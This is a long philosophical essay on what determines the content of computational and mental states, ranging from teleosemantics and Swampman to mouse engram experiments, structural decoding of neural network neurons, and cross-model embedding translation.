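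Gualtiero Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that facts outside the device select the computation, but denies that they have to involve content. On the view Piccinini defended in 2008 and 2015, it is enough to know what the device does for the larger system, including which outside events affect its inputs and what its outputs bring about. For a computer, these might involve the keyboard and the display, and for an animal, the sense organs and the muscles. Suppose the device with three levels controls an arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when it is middle or low. The arm treats middle and low outputs alike, so the device computes AND, and nobody has to say what the voltages represent. (Shagrir now lists Piccinini's more recent work alongside Dewhurst's, among views that leave the interpretation of a gate as AND or OR out of the computation.)

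Shagrir replies that we can group the arm's movements in more than one way too. We might look closer and find that a middle output moves the arm slightly. If slight movements count as staying still, the device computes AND, but if they count as movements, it computes OR. We could look beyond the arm and notice that only large movements reach the apples on a tree. But slight movements may turn out to reach the small apples.

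The small apples are also a problem for Shagrir. A middle output might mean "no apple" or "small apple", and whether it belongs with high outputs depends on whether the signal is about apples in general or only large ones. Shagrir assumes that the signals have definite contents, but whatever gives them those contents must determine which of these the signal is about.

Piccinini could answer by appealing to function. Perhaps only what the arm is supposed to do matters, not everything it happens to do. If its job is to pick apples large enough to sell, then reaching a small one is just a side effect, and slight movements don't count. For a fruit-picking robot, the designer's plans may determine what the job is. Nobody designed an animal's limb, so its job would have to come from something else, such as how the limbs of the animal's ancestors helped them survive.

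## Do history and function fix what a record says?

The designer of a fruit-picking robot can explain what the robot's signals are for, but stored data often outlasts both the people who could explain it and the software that could read it. Suppose a weather station closed in 1994 and left a file of measurements written by a program that no computer can now run. An archive could copy the file perfectly for centuries without anyone being able to read it.

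### A file without its software

Archivists call the information needed to interpret data *representation information*. CCSDS's *Recommended Practice for an OAIS Reference Model* (2012), a standard for archives written by a committee of space agencies, defines it as the information that maps data into more meaningful concepts. *Structure information* specifies how bits represent numbers, characters or pixels. *Semantic information* covers their meaning, including the language of a text or the units of a measurement. If the station stored temperatures as floating-point numbers, the structure information includes the rule that turns 42 C8 00 00 into 100, and the semantic information includes that this is a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit.

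The archive has to write all this down, and a later reader may need help with what it wrote:

| To understand | A reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| the bytes 42 C8 00 00 | the floating-point rule and the unit |
| the text file that explains the rule and the unit | ASCII |
| the words in the text file | English |
| the abbreviation "°F" | the Fahrenheit scale |

This is the same regress Hofstadter discussed for coded messages. Kilbride, who writes for the Digital Preservation Coalition, calls it "a sort of recursive absurdity", because it seems to require a map of all knowledge before anyone can make sense of a single file.

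CCSDS's standard ends the regress at what an archive's readers already know. Each archive defines a *designated community*, the readers who should be able to understand its holdings, and works out their existing knowledge, which the standard calls their *knowledge base*. The archive only has to supply what they lack. RODA's *Representation Information* gives the example of an image file. If the readers know what a JPEG is, a note that the file is a JPEG could be enough. The Digital Curation Centre expects that even readers who know the data well will need something more, perhaps the meaning of a particular variable.

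An archive could instead keep a working copy of the original software, which has the rules built in. CCSDS warns against relying on this, because working software is harder to preserve than documents. If only a description of the format survives, someone has to write a new program. *Representation information from planets* (2008) reports one prediction that such a program would reproduce only the gross functions of the old one, and adds that it might do better or much worse.

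A community's knowledge also changes, so archives have to keep checking it. ISO's *Space Data System Practices*, the 2025 edition of the standard, adds a task called Preservation Watch for this purpose. Suppose an archive neglects this task, and by 2090 nobody remembers the Fahrenheit scale. Readers who see a temperature recorded as 40 will all assume it is in Celsius and agree that there was a heatwave, when the temperature was actually 4.4 °C.

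A community's shared knowledge therefore helps people find out what a record means, but it doesn't determine that meaning. The readers of 2090 are wrong because the station's staff set up the thermometer and the program to record temperatures in Fahrenheit long before they read the record.

### What is the frog's signal for?

Many philosophers think that mental states get their content in a similar way, with evolution or learning in place of the staff. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that what a mental representation is about depends at least partly on functions. Defenders of this approach, often called *teleosemantics*, usually explain a thing's function by what natural selection or a similar process favoured it for. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped animals survive, and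 a diseased heart that can't pump still has this function. Similarly, a mental state can have the function of indicating something even when that thing is absent, so the approach allows for mistakes, which theories based only on speakers' dispositions had trouble doing.

The usual example is a frog. When something small and dark moves across its field of view, cells in its visual system fire and the frog snaps. In a pond, the thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a metal pellet in a laboratory. The cells' signal could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The frog is mistaken about the pellet on the first two readings but not on the third.

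The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with *indication*, the relation that tree rings, for example, have to the age of a tree. Indication can't be mistaken, because a state that occurs when no fly is present does not indicate a fly. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that a state comes to represent something when learning puts it in control of a movement because of what it indicates. The state then has the function of indicating that thing, and can be mistaken because it can fail to perform that function.

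Dretske had already noticed that functions might be indeterminate. Some bacteria in northern seas contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. The field there points downwards, so they swim away from the surface, where the oxygen is poisonous to them. A bar magnet can make them swim up instead, which kills them. The bacteria's magnets may have misrepresented where the oxygen is, or correctly represented the direction of the local field. Dretske thought nothing about such a simple organism would determine which of these is right.

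His 1986 solution requires an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. Suppose a bird reacts the same way to a hawk's outline, its cry and the alarm calls of other birds, and keeps learning new cues. The bird's internal state no longer indicates any particular cue, but it still indicates a hawk. The solution doesn't give a frog's signal a single content if the frog's snapping depends on one fixed set of visual cues.

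Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, argues that a signal's content depends on its *consumer*, the mechanism that uses it. On her account, the content is the condition that has to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains why such consumers survived. The frog's signal triggers a system whose job is to get food into the stomach. That system helped the frog's ancestors when the signal coincided with food, but not when it coincided with something merely small and dark. So the signal means something like "food here", and snapping at the pellet is a mistake.

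Millikan doesn't require signals to be reliable. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Even if nine slaps out of ten were false alarms, a slap would still mean danger, because the true alarms are the reason beavers have kept responding to slaps.

Karen Neander looks at how an animal produces the signal. As Collier summarizes her account in *Seeing Past Causes*, a non-conceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. A frog's eye responds to a fly's size, darkness and movement, but not to its nutrients. On Neander's account, therefore, the signal means roughly "small dark moving thing", and the frog has seen the pellet correctly. Mistakes are still possible, as when toads with damage to a certain part of the brain also snap at large moving objects.

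| Account | What the frog's signal means | Is snapping at the pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | no single thing, if the cues are fixed | no definite answer |
| Millikan | food | yes |
| Neander | small dark moving thing | no |

Collier compares Neander's account with theories on which a state has the function of varying with some condition, whether or not that condition causes the state. If a bird had an organ that worked like a barometer, its signal could mean a coming storm on such a theory, but only low pressure on Neander's, because a storm that has not arrived yet can't cause the signal. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, notes that Neander limits her account to simple, non-conceptual states, so it does not try to explain how a person can think about flies.

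### What selection can't separate

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that evolution can't settle which of these readings is correct. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were food. Frogs that snapped at small dark moving things caught the same flies as frogs that snapped at food, and left as many offspring. Fodor concluded that a biologist could describe the signal's function either way. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* treats the claim that functions are indeterminate as the main objection to teleological theories.

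But selection sometimes depends on only one of two properties that always occur together. The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that sorts balls by passing them through layers with smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. They get through because they are small, since a small red ball would get through too. In the same way, every beating heart makes a noise, but the noise did not help animals survive, so making it is not the heart's function.

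Sober's distinction works when only one of the properties made a difference, but in the frog's case both did. Being small, dark and moving made the frog snap at the fly, and being nutritious made the snap useful. Neander chooses the earlier step and Millikan the later one, and Fodor can ask what in the history of frogs favours either choice.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to answer him, and reports a consensus that none of their answers is convincing. It singles out Millikan's proposal and Manolo Martínez's from 2013 as the most promising. Martínez appeals to whatever makes the properties occur together. Small dark moving things in a pond tend to be edible because they are insects, and insect biology explains both why they look and move that way and why they are edible. This may be the best answer, but like Lewis's account of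 reference, it relies on the world having objective kinds.

In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out content as fine-grained as we assume mental representations to have. This may not matter for frogs. A frog never needs to consider whether something small and dark is also food, so perhaps its signal has no content finer than "the thing to snap at". But a person can see a small dark fly and wonder whether it is edible, so a theory of her thoughts has to distinguish being a small dark fly from being edible. Anyone who uses biological function to decide what a neural circuit computes must also address Fodor's objection.

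### A coin machine in Panama

In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a drinks machine called the two-bitser, after "two bits", an old nickname for the US quarter. The machine goes into a state called Q when somebody inserts a quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, which is an error. Panama's quarter-balboa is so similar to the quarter that it puts the machine into Q too.

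Suppose the owner sends the machine to Panama, where a company installs it to accept quarter-balboas:

| Coin | State of the machine | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Q | correct | mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Q | mistake | correct |

Nobody has altered the machine, but its correct responses now count as mistakes, and vice versa. An engineer who took it apart on the ship could find out which coins produce Q, but to learn which of them Q is supposed to detect, she would need to know where the machine was going and why. If function determines content, then the content of Q can change while the mechanism stays the same.

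Dennett thought there might be no exact moment at which the meaning of Q changed. It could have changed when the owner signed the contract, when the company plugged the machine in, or when the first customer bought a drink. He made the same point about frogs. Suppose a zoo keeps frogs in a place without flies and feeds them by throwing food pellets past them. If the frogs' signal means "fly", the frogs make a lucky mistake each time they catch a pellet. But if the frogs that catch pellets best leave the most offspring for a thousand generations, it seems more accurate to say that the signal detects pellets, although no particular generation was the first in which it did.

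Searle would object that Q means something only because people use the machine, whereas our thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett replied that natural selection shaped us somewhat as the engineers shaped the two-bitser, and that no deeper fact settles what our thoughts are about when their functions don't settle it. A defender of teleosemantics can accept that functions come from history without accepting that they are often indefinite. But selection is gradual, so she has to decide how much of the past counts, and any cut-off will probably look arbitrary.

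### Swampman

In 1987, Davidson imagined a creature with no history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys his body, and by chance the tree's molecules rearrange into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends and seems to write articles about radical interpretation.

Davidson thought that Swampman could not mean anything by the word "house", because he had never learned it by encountering houses. On most teleological theories he has no beliefs or memories either, since nothing in his brain has been selected for anything. On these theories he is like a memory chip that powers up with 42 C8 00 00 in it by accident. Many philosophers find it absurd to deny that he has meanings, beliefs and memories, because he would behave just as Davidson would have.

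Dretske defended it with another imagined accident. Suppose lightning creates a copy of your car, and a needle on its dashboard doesn't move when you put fuel in the tank. In your own car, that would mean the fuel gauge was broken. In the copy, nobody ever gave the needle the job of measuring fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything. The British philosopher David Papineau instead argues that teleosemantics is a discovery about what beliefs are, like the discovery that water is H₂O, not an analysis of the word "belief". Imagining a clear, drinkable liquid made of something else doesn't refute the chemistry, and on his view imagining Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics either.

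On some versions of the theory, Swampman would lack content only briefly. Dretske's version allows functions to come from an individual's own learning, so Swampman could start to acquire them as soon as he learned something new.

These replies make the theory consistent, but they limit what history explains. A scientist who could decode Davidson's memories from his brain could use the same decoder to predict Swampman's next remark equally well. She might find an apparent memory of writing a paper in 1973, although Swampman did not exist then. Swampman's history affects whether his brain state is a memory of anything, but not what he will do next.

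### Reversing a memory in mice

The Swampman thought experiment can't be tested, but neuroscientists can change how an animal responds to a stored memory. They call the physical trace of a memory an *engram*. *Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory* defines an engram as a lasting change in a network of neurons. Under this definition, activity in some of those neurons during an experience causes the change, and part of the original experience can later reactivate it.

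Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, tagged memory traces in male mice. They used genetic engineering so that neurons active during a chosen experience would make a light-sensitive protein, and they switched the tagging off at other times with an antibiotic in the mice's food. They could then make the tagged neurons fire by shining blue light through an optical fibre. The tagged neurons were in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that encodes information about places, in some mice and in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, in others.

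While the tagging was on, some mice received four electric shocks in a box, and others spent two hours with a female. Two days later, each mouse explored a chamber where entering one end turned on the light. Mice with a tagged fear memory avoided that end more than control mice did, and mice with a tagged reward memory were more attracted to it. Both effects occurred whether the tagged neurons were in the hippocampus or the amygdala.

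The researchers then gave the mice the opposite experience while the light reactivated the original neurons. Mice that had received shocks now met two females for 12 minutes, and mice that had met a female now received shocks. Two days later, the team tested the light again:

| Tagged neurons | First experience | Second experience, with light | Mice | New response to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
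| Hippocampus | shocks | females | 16 | attraction |
| Hippocampus | female | shocks | 17 | avoidance |
| Amygdala | shocks | females | 19 | no attraction |
| Amygdala | female | shocks | 30 | no avoidance |

Shining light on the hippocampal neurons now produced the opposite response, compared with one control group that lacked the light-sensitive protein and another that received the light but not the second experience. Redondo and colleagues report statistics that imply P values of about 0.016 for the change from fear to reward and 0.047 for the change from reward to fear, which is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

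The mice were also tested in the box where they had been shocked, which they had not entered since. The 27 mice with tagged hippocampal neurons froze less than they had during the original shocks, while the 29 with tagged amygdala neurons froze more. So the procedure had changed how the mice responded to a real place as well as to the light. Redondo and colleagues conclude that individual amygdala cells are probably wired to drive either fear or reward, but not both.

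After the reversal, light on the hippocampus reactivated about the same share of the tagged neurons there as before, but fewer of the amygdala neurons from the original experience. This suggests that the hippocampal neurons' connections to those amygdala neurons had weakened.

The hippocampal neurons resemble the two-bitser in that they gained a new role while remaining the same neurons. They differ in that the procedure changed connections in the mouse's brain, whereas the two-bitser's owners changed nothing inside it. A scientist who looked only at which hippocampal neurons belonged to the trace might not be able to tell whether it would attract or frighten the mouse, but she might find out by following their connections to the amygdala. The experiment is therefore a good reason to interpret a trace together with the circuits that use it, but it does not show that the physical facts about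 the whole brain leave the trace's meaning open.

It is also unclear whether the content of the hippocampal trace changed. It did if the trace meant "danger", but if the trace meant "that box", only the mouse's feeling about the box changed. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a review of later work, favours the second reading. It describes recordings from another part of the hippocampus, in which sugar and the smell of a female activated separate groups of neurons although mice like both. The response to each stimulus stayed stable even when the experimenters reversed whether the mice found it pleasant.

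*Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* (Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues, 2022) reports that separate groups of neurons within the hippocampus itself store good and bad memories. This need not contradict the review, because good and bad experiences usually differ in many other ways, and the separate groups might be recording those differences.

A trace can also affect behaviour without standing for any particular movement. In the preprint *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026) trained mice to switch between tasks depending on the context. When the team reactivated the engram for one context, the mice applied that context's decision rule rather than making a fixed response. If the rule were "go towards the sound", for example, the same trace would send a mouse left or right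 depending on where the sound came from. Someone who saw only a trial in which the mouse went left could easily misread the trace as "go left".

Sometimes a memory trace survives even though the animal can no longer use it normally. *How Fear Memory is Updated* describes how drugs that block the production of new proteins can make an animal lose a fear memory, and how scientists can reverse the loss by artificially activating the neurons they tagged during training. The scientists can do this without knowing how to read the memory, because the animal's own brain produces the fear response, much as an archivist who has kept the original software can open a file without knowing how to decode it. They know which experience the memory comes from because they were present at the training.

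## Can structure alone fix what a learned state represents?

A scientist who hadn't seen the mouse's training and had only a wiring diagram of its brain would have to work from the brain's *structure*, the pattern of relations among its parts. Some philosophers and scientists think this could be enough, because a state's place in the pattern may determine what it represents. Neural networks are a good way to test this idea because researchers can train thousands of them on one task and keep a full record of the training.

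### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that someone who knew only its structure would know almost nothing about the world.

Suppose we know that there are three hidden things, and that some relation holds between the first and the second, between the second and the third, and in no other case. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so any three things have a relation with this structure. If they are a spoon, the moon and the number 7, the relation is the set of pairs (spoon, moon) and (moon, 7). Three things have nine ordered pairs, so there are 2^9 = 512 relations among them, including one for every structure that a relation among three things could have. From the claim that some relation has a given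 structure, we therefore learn only how many things there are. Russell conceded this in a letter to Newman.

We can repair the claim by specifying the relation, but this requires more than structure. For example, "The first chases the second, the second chases the third, and there is no other chasing" could easily be false. To understand it, though, we have to know what chasing is. Russell might have limited the claim to real or important relations, but Newman thought that Russell could not explain which relations these were without going beyond structure. Anyone who accepts Lewis's natural properties could use them to supply this restriction.

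The same issue comes up for neural networks. A researcher can specify and measure a relation between two artificial neurons, such as how similar their connections are. To claim that the neurons have the same structure as the digits they detect, she must also specify a relation between digits. The digit 3 is close to 8 if the relation is how alike they look, but closer to 4 if it is their order in counting.

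### Maps without names

Even when the relation is fixed, structure may not distinguish every element. If a railway map shows three unnamed stations in a row, we can swap the two end stations and keep every connection. This swap is a *symmetry*, a rearrangement of the elements that leaves all their relations unchanged. Someone with a named copy of the map could identify the middle station, but would have one bit of uncertainty about which end station is which.

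Now take a map with six stations. A, B and C form a triangle, a branch runs from A through D to E, and a shorter branch runs from B to F.

| Station | Connected to | How to find it without its name |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | where the long branch meets the triangle |
| B | A, C, F | where the short branch meets the triangle |
| C | A, B | the corner with no branch |
| D | A, E | the middle of the long branch |
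| E | D | the end of the long branch |
| F | B | the end of the short branch |

Each of these descriptions fits a different station, so the map's only symmetry is the one that leaves every station in place. There are 6! = 720 ways to write the six names on the map, and exactly one matches a copy with the names on it.

Proxy functions can reinterpret even a map without symmetries, because they reinterpret the relations along with the names. The world of Tabitha, Fido and Polly also has no symmetries, since only Tabitha sleeps and the chasing runs in one direction, but the shifted interpretation still kept every sentence true. A lack of symmetry therefore helps determine the interpretation only if something else fixes what the relations are.

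### Naming the neurons in a network

Lässig tested whether structure could identify the parts of a trained network. He used small networks that learn to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Each network has 784 input neurons (one per pixel), two middle layers of 50 neurons each, and ten output neurons (one per digit). He trained some in the standard way and others with *dropout*, which switches off a random 20% of the middle neurons at each step so the network can't rely on any one of them. The two kinds recognised digits almost equally well.

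He then shuffled the output neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for without showing the network any images. Each output neuron has 50 connection weights. The *cosine similarity* of two neurons is 1 if their lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Comparing all ten neurons with each other gives a ten-by-ten table of similarities, with 45 different pairs.

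Lässig made a reference table by averaging the tables of five networks whose output neurons he had labelled. For each test network, he tried all 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons and kept the one whose table was closest to the reference. He also built a second kind of decoder by training a neural network on 800 labelled networks to label a single neuron.

| Training | Neurons identified by matching tables | Neurons identified by the learned decoder |
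|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | about 75% |
| Standard | 38% | about 25% |
| None | 12% | about 10% |

An accuracy of 38%, compared with 10% for guessing, means only that the uncertainty about a neuron's digit has fallen from 3.3 bits to at most 2.9. In the standard networks, many wrong orderings matched the reference nearly as well as the correct one, even when the correct one matched best, so these tables have something like near-symmetries.

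Lässig repeated the matching with fewer neurons from the dropout networks. With two, he could do no better than guessing and got half of them right, because the first neuron is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first, so swapping them doesn't change the table. Three neurons can have three different similarities, in which case swapping any two does change it. As he added neurons, the accuracy rose further above chance, reaching ten times the chance level with all ten.

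The learned decoder did much worse when it was given only the similarities between the target neuron and the other nine, without the similarities among those nine. The wider pattern matters for the six stations too, because B and A each have three connections and a traveller has to look further along the branches to tell them apart.

For the input neurons, Lässig trained a decoder to estimate how far each neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image. Its estimates accounted for 84% of the variation in distance in the standard networks and 70% in the dropout networks. Distance from the centre gives less information than the pixel's position, because a pixel on the left edge is as far from the centre as its mirror image on the right. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the connections distinguish left from right.

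### Where did the labels come from?

Lässig concludes that in the dropout networks structure alone "completely determines what each neuron represents". But the names of the digits came from the five labelled networks. Without those labels, he could still have matched neurons across networks. He might have learned that the fourth neuron in one network plays the same role as the seventh in another, but not that this role was to detect 3s.

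The matching procedure also produces an answer when the network hasn't learned digits. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format and with the same number of categories as the digit collection. Given a network trained on these pictures, the procedure would assign digits to the neurons for boots and shirts. Lässig did train a decoder, also on labelled examples, to tell which of the two collections a network had learned from. It was right 99.8% of the time for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones.

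Lässig acknowledges that his measure assumes a context, but suggests that a universal decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer the context from structure too. Such a decoder might be very useful, but it would have to learn which structures usually go with which contents, and this knowledge would also be context. The decipherers of Linear B similarly needed to know Greek to recognise it in the script.

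A harder test would use two tasks with the same structure. Suppose somebody designed ten new letters that resembled one another exactly as the ten digits do, and networks trained on the letters developed the same table of similarities as networks trained on the digits. No decoder could tell from the table alone whether a neuron detected the digit 3 or the corresponding letter, although an experimenter could easily find out by showing the network pictures of both.

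Lässig anticipates the objection that his decoders are external. He replies that they discover a pattern already in the networks, whereas an image format imposes one. He is right about the pattern, because networks that started from different random weights are unlikely to agree by accident. Their shared table is good evidence that they learned the same task. But it doesn't follow that the pattern gives a neuron its content. An output neuron for 3 in a standard network responds to 3s about as reliably as one in a dropout network. It would be odd to call the standard neuron's content more ambiguous because other standard networks have different tables.

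This matters more for Lässig's purpose than for an engineer's. He wants to know whether a brain state could determine the content of an experience by itself, with no outside decoder. If it could, the content wouldn't depend on comparison with a set of labelled brains.

### When can data reveal the original variables?

Lässig's dropout networks agreed with one another, but we might want a guarantee that successful learners will agree. Statisticians study this as *identifiability*. A model is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, only one version of it fits the data, or if the versions that fit differ only in harmless ways, such as the order of the variables.

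Suppose students' exam results depend on two hidden abilities, mathematical (m) and verbal (v). The abilities are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair of values is

p(m, v) = (1/2π) exp(−(m² + v²)/2)

A rival psychologist proposes two different variables, general ability g and a tilt t towards mathematics:

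g = (m + v)/√2, t = (m − v)/√2

She has rotated the axes by 45 degrees and reversed one of them. Squaring and adding gives g² + t² = m² + v², so the density of g and t has the same form as that of m and v, and g and t are also independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. If a physics score is 3m + v, it is also 2√2 g + √2 t, and any other exam score can be rewritten in the same way. Both theories therefore predict the same distribution of scores, however many students take the exams. The same is true for a rotation through any other angle.

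If the theories make claims about causes, they differ in more than their labels. A tutor who improves only mathematical ability would change both g and t, while one who improves only general ability would change both m and v. An experiment with tutors might show which theory is right, but more exam results of the same kind would not.

The problem comes from the bell curve's shape. Suppose instead that each ability is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. If g is √2, both abilities must be +1, so t must be 0. If g is 0, t must be √2 or −√2. So g and t are not independent, and an analyst who assumes that the hidden variables are independent can rule out g and t as those variables. More generally, Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if independent sources mix linearly without losing information, and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine the sources up to their order, sign and scale.

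Extra information can also help when the variables are Gaussian. Suppose the psychologist knows which school each student attends, and in one school m has a variance of 4 while v still has a variance of 1. In that school, g and t have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6. If she has good reason to assume that the two abilities are independent within every school, she can rule out g and t.

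Most neural networks mix their variables non-linearly. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is then not enough to identify the sources, even if they are not Gaussian, because the same data can be turned into independent variables in infinitely many ways. Later theorems show that the sources can be identified with additional information, such as the time or category of each observation. An analyst can then find the right axes, but still has to look at the exams to learn that one of them represents mathematical ability.

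### What do language models share?

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word. In the usual design, the text so far, x, produces a final internal state f(x), which is a list of d numbers. The model also stores a list of d numbers g(y) for each possible token y. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the results to get a score f(x)·g(y), and turns the scores into probabilities:

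p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all possible tokens y′. In 2021, Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Durk Kingma showed that two models of this kind that assign exactly the same probabilities must have the same final states up to a linear map, if their tokens are varied enough. The proof is short:

1. Compare each token y with a fixed token y₀. The sum cancels, so log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
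2. If models 1 and 2 give the same probabilities, then f₁(x)·(g₁(y) − g₁(y₀)) = f₂(x)·(g₂(y) − g₂(y₀)) for every x and y.
3. Choose d tokens, and make the d differences for model 1 the rows of a matrix M₁, and those for model 2 the rows of M₂. Then M₁f₁(x) = M₂f₂(x).
4. If the tokens are varied enough for M₁ to have an inverse, f₁(x) = M₁⁻¹M₂f₂(x). The matrix M₁⁻¹M₂ does not depend on x, so one linear map converts every state of model 2 into the matching state of model 1.

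A linear map can still change the angles between a model's states. If we multiply the first number in every f(x) by ten and divide the first number in every g(y) by ten, the model makes the same predictions, but two texts that were close neighbours may no longer be. If the original model encodes something along a straight direction, so does the rescaled one, but the cosine similarities that Lässig compared could be quite different.

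Real models also never give exactly the same probabilities. Beatrix Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that models with nearly the same predictions need not have similar internal states, even if we allow for a linear map. If separately trained models turn out to share their angles and neighbours, the theorem doesn't explain why.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

Other models turn a whole passage into a single list of numbers, called a *text embedding*. Search engines use embeddings because passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Two models trained separately will usually give the same passage completely different lists. It is easy to learn a translation between the two models from passages that both have embedded. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn one without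 any such matched examples.

Their method, vec2vec, starts with embeddings of a million passages from one model and a different million from the other. It trains networks that convert both kinds of embedding into a shared space and back out again, with four requirements:

- Translated embeddings should be statistically indistinguishable from real ones, according to a separate network trained to spot the difference.
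- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- So should an embedding that goes to the other model and back.
- Two passages that are similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards.

To test their translations, Jha and colleagues measured how often a translated embedding was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the other 8,191 in the batch. The table gives this share for some of the pairs they tried, along with the results of a later method, mini-vec2vec.

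| From → to | No translation | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stella → GTR | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| E5 → GTE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row shows that some pairs hardly need translating. E5, GTE and Stella are all derived from an earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings match almost perfectly without translation. Pairings among these three make up six of the twenty pairings of text-only models. In the other fourteen, untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance, but vec2vec scored between 0.82 and 1.00.

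Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced most of this machinery with a linear map and needed far fewer passages, about 26,000 from each model. His method begins much as Lässig's does. It sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, makes a table of the similarities between their centres, and looks for the ordering of one model's clusters that makes the two tables match best. There are too many orderings to try them all, so it uses an approximate search and combines the results of 30 rounds. It then describes each passage by its similarity to every matched cluster centre, which is enough to find rough counterparts in the other model. Finally, it finds the rotation that best fits these pairs and repeatedly improves it. This takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor.

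Unlike Lässig, neither team used labelled examples to connect the two structures. Both assumed that the two sets of passages were English text of a similar kind, and the translations were less reliable when this changed. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and answers from Wikipedia, and it also worked well on tweets. On hospital records, though, translations between E5 and GTR were right only 1% of the time in each direction. They were still better than random, since the correct record ranked on average about 1,000th or 1,400th out of 8,192, depending on the direction. Translations to and from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, ranged from 0% to 72% correct.

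The training was also unstable. For two unrelated models, only three of fifteen runs reached 80% accuracy, and Jha and colleagues used the best of several runs for their main results. Dar's method was much more consistent, but it often settled on a worse match between GTR and GTE until he raised the number of clusters from 20 to 30. Even then, it sometimes got only about 90% right. Someone with no matching passages couldn't use accuracy to pick out the good runs and would need some other sign that a translation had worked.

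These methods have consequences for privacy. Jha and colleagues took embeddings of 50 Enron emails, translated them into the space of a model they could run, and used an existing program to reconstruct the texts. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of the emails, according to an AI judge.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Jha and colleagues see vec2vec as support for a strong form of the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. According to this hypothesis, neural networks become more alike internally as they become more capable, because they are all converging on one statistical model of reality. Even a model trained only on images and one trained only on text should converge. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

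Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that a language model placed closest to the picture's caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten pictures. More capable language models tended to share more neighbours with vision models.

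In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that large models can look more similar than they are. Some measures give higher scores by chance when the lists of numbers being compared are longer, and researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more chances to find a good one in a deeper model. To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the captions and measured how high unrelated data would score. After the correction, the correlation between the language models' capability and a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

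You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement is not just local. For each model, they drew the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one network, then compared which items were linked. Agreement about the links rose with capability, much as agreement about neighbours did. But such a network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total, so this measure is partly local. Their result about distances is clearer. When they also required the lengths of shared links to agree to within roughly 1%, the scores fell to about 6% of their earlier values. Such a strict test was bound to lower the scores, but the advantage of more capable models also shrank.

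Agreement about neighbours may depend on having few items to choose from. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) started with the same 1,024 items, where a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. When the pool grew to 15 million items, the share fell to 0.8%. Two vision models, or two language models, continued to agree. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions, the two models can have different but sensible neighbours, such as a car photographed from the same angle for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories without converging on a single representation.

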